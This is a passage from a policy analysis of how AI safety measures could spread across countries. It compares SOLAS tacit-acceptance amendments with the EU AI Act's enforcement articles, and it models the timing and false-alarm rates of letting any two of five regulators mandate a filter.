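Sixteen countries had opposed the framework from the start, so it was never an agreed fix. The October adjournment also held up a narrower measure, a zone with stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, but governments adopted it at their next meeting, in spring 2026. The zone enters into force on 1 September 2027, about 16 months after adoption, and the limits apply a year after that (inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again*, 2026).

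AI has no treaty with a comparable procedure, and governments would have to accept the first such treaty individually, as they did with SOLAS. They would also need to choose the blocking threshold carefully. The tonnage rule protects countries with large fleets, but a rule based on each country's share of frontier developers would let the United States block any amendment alone. If the rule counted only countries, it would take four out of ten AI bodies to block an amendment.

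If the leading AI model keeps changing about every seven weeks, it would change about 11 times during even an 18-month wait for an amendment to take effect. Tacit acceptance would therefore suit lasting duties, such as reporting incidents to every affected country, much better than it would suit a filter for one named model.

### How the EU spreads one country's order

Under Articles 79 and 81 of the EU's AI Act, a single national authority can start a process that obliges all the others to act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged.

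When a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company must correct every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU. If the company complies, the fix reaches all 27 member states before any other authority acts.

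If the company doesn't comply, the authority restricts the system on its own market and notifies the European Commission and the other countries. The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission may object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
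| The Commission decides, if anyone has objected | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system on their own markets "without undue delay". The other authorities must do the same if the Commission upholds a disputed measure. If the Commission rejects the measure, the first country must withdraw it.

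Unlike a SOLAS amendment, the restriction doesn't take effect everywhere on one date, because each authority still has to issue its own order. The Act doesn't say how many days they have to do this. If the other 26 took half a month each on average, the last would act after about 1.9 months, using the earlier formula for the slowest of several reviews. For an ordinary breach with no objections, that would be about five and a half months after the first order. The procedure sets a deadline of sorts, but the other authorities may act sooner.

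The first authority's evaluation and the Commission's decision under Article 82 have no deadline either. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A system with a newly discovered danger could easily fall into this category, because the people who wrote the requirements would not have known about the danger.

### What the procedure covers so far

National authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but they can use Article 79 against few breaches until the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. For now, the procedure mainly covers prohibited practices and the transparency duties that began in August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes these transparency duties, which include labelling deepfakes and making chatbots identify themselves as automated. The 30-day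 objection period also covers the December ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

The July amendments also moved responsibility for the best-known AI products, including ChatGPT and Grok on X, from national authorities to the AI Office. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms. Exceptions include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities still handle other systems, such as a small company's "nudification" app built on someone else's model.

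Italy could still restrict ChatGPT under data-protection law if the lead-authority rule allowed it, but under the AI Act it would have to ask the AI Office to act.

For general-purpose models themselves, Article 88 gives all enforcement powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. One decision covers the whole EU, so there is no chain of national measures and no objection period. Asked about the OpenAI agent incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But if the AI Office is slow, national authorities cannot use the Act to go first and can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

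There appears to be no public record of an authority using Article 79. The AI Office made its August requests for information under different articles. The recipients included more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 79 and 81 require authorities to notify one another but not the public, so an authority could have taken a measure without outsiders knowing. More likely, no case has arisen yet because only four months have passed and few duties are enforceable.

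### Letting any two of five bodies decide

The objection period matters because the AI Act lets any one of 27 countries start the process. If all 27 independently reviewed the same harmless system and each had a 5% chance of wrongly condemning it, there would be a 75% chance of at least one mistaken restriction. Requiring a second finding would prevent most of these mistakes with little extra delay.

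Suppose five bodies agree in advance that a filter becomes compulsory in all their countries once any two of them find that it is needed. They all start reviewing on the same day. As in the basic delay model, each review takes two months on average and varies in the same way. The first finishes after 2/5 of a month on average, and the second takes a further 2/4:

0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 months

If one of the five bodies never acts, the other four produce two findings after an average of 2/4 + 2/3, or about 1.2 months. A one-month objection period raises that average to 2.2 months, compared with 1.9 months if all five bodies act. When all five started together but each decided only for itself, the last country took an average of 4.6 months.

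If each of the five bodies independently and mistakenly recommends an unnecessary filter 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none does so, about a 20% chance (5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴) that exactly one does, and a 2.3% chance that two or more do.

The table gives times in months before any objection period. Its last column assumes that most mistakes affect all five bodies together.

| Who can trigger the filter | Average time | If one body never acts | False alarms, independent mistakes | False alarms, mostly shared mistakes |
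|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named leader | 2.0 | Never, if it is the leader | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.4 | 0.5 | 23% | 9% |
| Any two of five | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Any three of five | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| All five | 4.6 | Never | Almost none | 4.0% |

If the bodies make mistakes independently, acting once any two of five agree is faster and more accurate than following a single leader. It also misses fewer real problems. If each body recognises a needed filter 80% of the time, a single leader misses one in five, while the two-of-five rule misses fewer than one in 100. The two-of-five rule's average time then rises from 0.9 months to 1.3, because some reviews wrongly reject the filter.

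Shared mistakes remove most of the gain in accuracy. In the last column, a flawed test misleads all five bodies in 4% of cases, and each body's own mistakes raise its total error rate to 5%. The two-of-five rule then misfires in 4.1% of cases, compared with 5% for a single leader. A higher threshold hardly helps, because a mistake that all five bodies make will meet any threshold. A second finding therefore adds little unless it comes from a different method and a separate review.

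The bodies can compare evidence during the objection month. If three reviews are still running when the second positive finding arrives, there is a 78% chance that at least one finishes within that month. The AI Act already lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement.

Four of the five bodies would have to refuse or stay silent to block the filter. However, two foreign findings could bind a country whose own experts disagree. The agreement could let that country opt out, as in shipping, but the filter would then not apply there.

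The rule also assumes that all five bodies can examine the model. If the US government had developers withhold a new model from every foreign tester, as it reportedly asked them to do with the British in September, no two bodies could report before the American one finished. Only a right of access or released model weights would solve that problem.

### Dates, thresholds, deadlines and emergency powers

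Governments can also reduce waiting without a voting rule. None of the four devices in the table gives a safety body access to a model it cannot otherwise test.

| Device | What it removes | Who could block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common start date | Waiting for another country's rules | A large country that misses the date, or legislators who postpone it | Ready countries wait for slower ones, and all adopt any mistake together |
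| Minimum-participation clause | Fear of being the only country with the rule | Any country whose share is needed to reach the threshold | Nobody is protected until enough countries join |
| Decide-or-explain deadline | Open-ended silence from a lead regulator | The lead regulator, by refusing with reasons | Some hurried decisions |
| Emergency national power | Waiting for anyone else's judgment | Nobody at first; a court or higher authority later | More mistaken restrictions |

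A common start date works much better when a country has to act deliberately to avoid it. The United States missed the banking regulators' agreed date just by not finishing its own rules. Legislators can postpone even a date set in binding law. The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main ones were due (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under a recital in that law, the Commission is to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be.

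Shared start dates can also delay measures that are ready. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) shows that a SOLAS amendment from May 2014 took 19 months to enter into force, while one from May 2016 took 43. The 2016 amendment started on 1 January 2020, the same day as amendments that governments adopted as late as May 2018, according to the list on i-law. Shipbuilders probably found one set of changes easier than several. But if the 2016 amendment had also taken 19 months, it would have applied two years sooner.

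A minimum-participation clause lets a country commit itself before others do, because its promise binds only when enough countries have joined. This helps a government that accepts the fix but fears losing investment if it acts alone. However, the threshold for "enough" can still make the agreement depend on one country. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it entered into force more than seven years after its adoption.

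An AI agreement that required the home countries of most frontier developers to join would give the United States the same veto. A threshold of any three out of five large markets would avoid that, but it could still fail through inaction, as the two-thirds rule in the 1960 SOLAS convention did. A country that would otherwise have acted alone might also use the unmet threshold as an excuse to wait.

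Under the AI Act, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under the office's exclusive control, the office now has four months to announce that it will use its powers or give reasons for refusing. It can't leave the request unanswered indefinitely, but it doesn't have to finish the case by then. Four months is also slow for a product already in use, given that Italy obtained its changes to ChatGPT in 29 days. The deadline doesn't cover requests about general-purpose models, for which Article 88 sets none.

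A country cannot impose such a deadline on a foreign regulator, but it can announce the date on which it will make its own decision, whether or not the foreign regulator has acted. The country gives up no sovereignty this way, and it risks a mistake only if foreign evidence arrives after that date and would have changed the decision.

Emergency powers allow the fastest action. Port inspectors normally accept a foreign ship's safety certificate. If they have clear grounds for believing that the ship's condition doesn't match the certificate, the SOLAS convention lets them stop the ship from sailing until it can sail without danger. They don't need permission from the country where the ship is registered. The power is narrow, which limits the harm from a mistake.

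A mistaken order against an AI product could do more damage. Under Article 81, a company might lose six months of sales in one country before the Commission rejected the restriction, and its customers would go without the product during that time. A short expiry date, such as the three-month limit on emergency measures in EU data-protection law, reduces that damage. The authority must also produce evidence quickly if it wants the restriction to continue.
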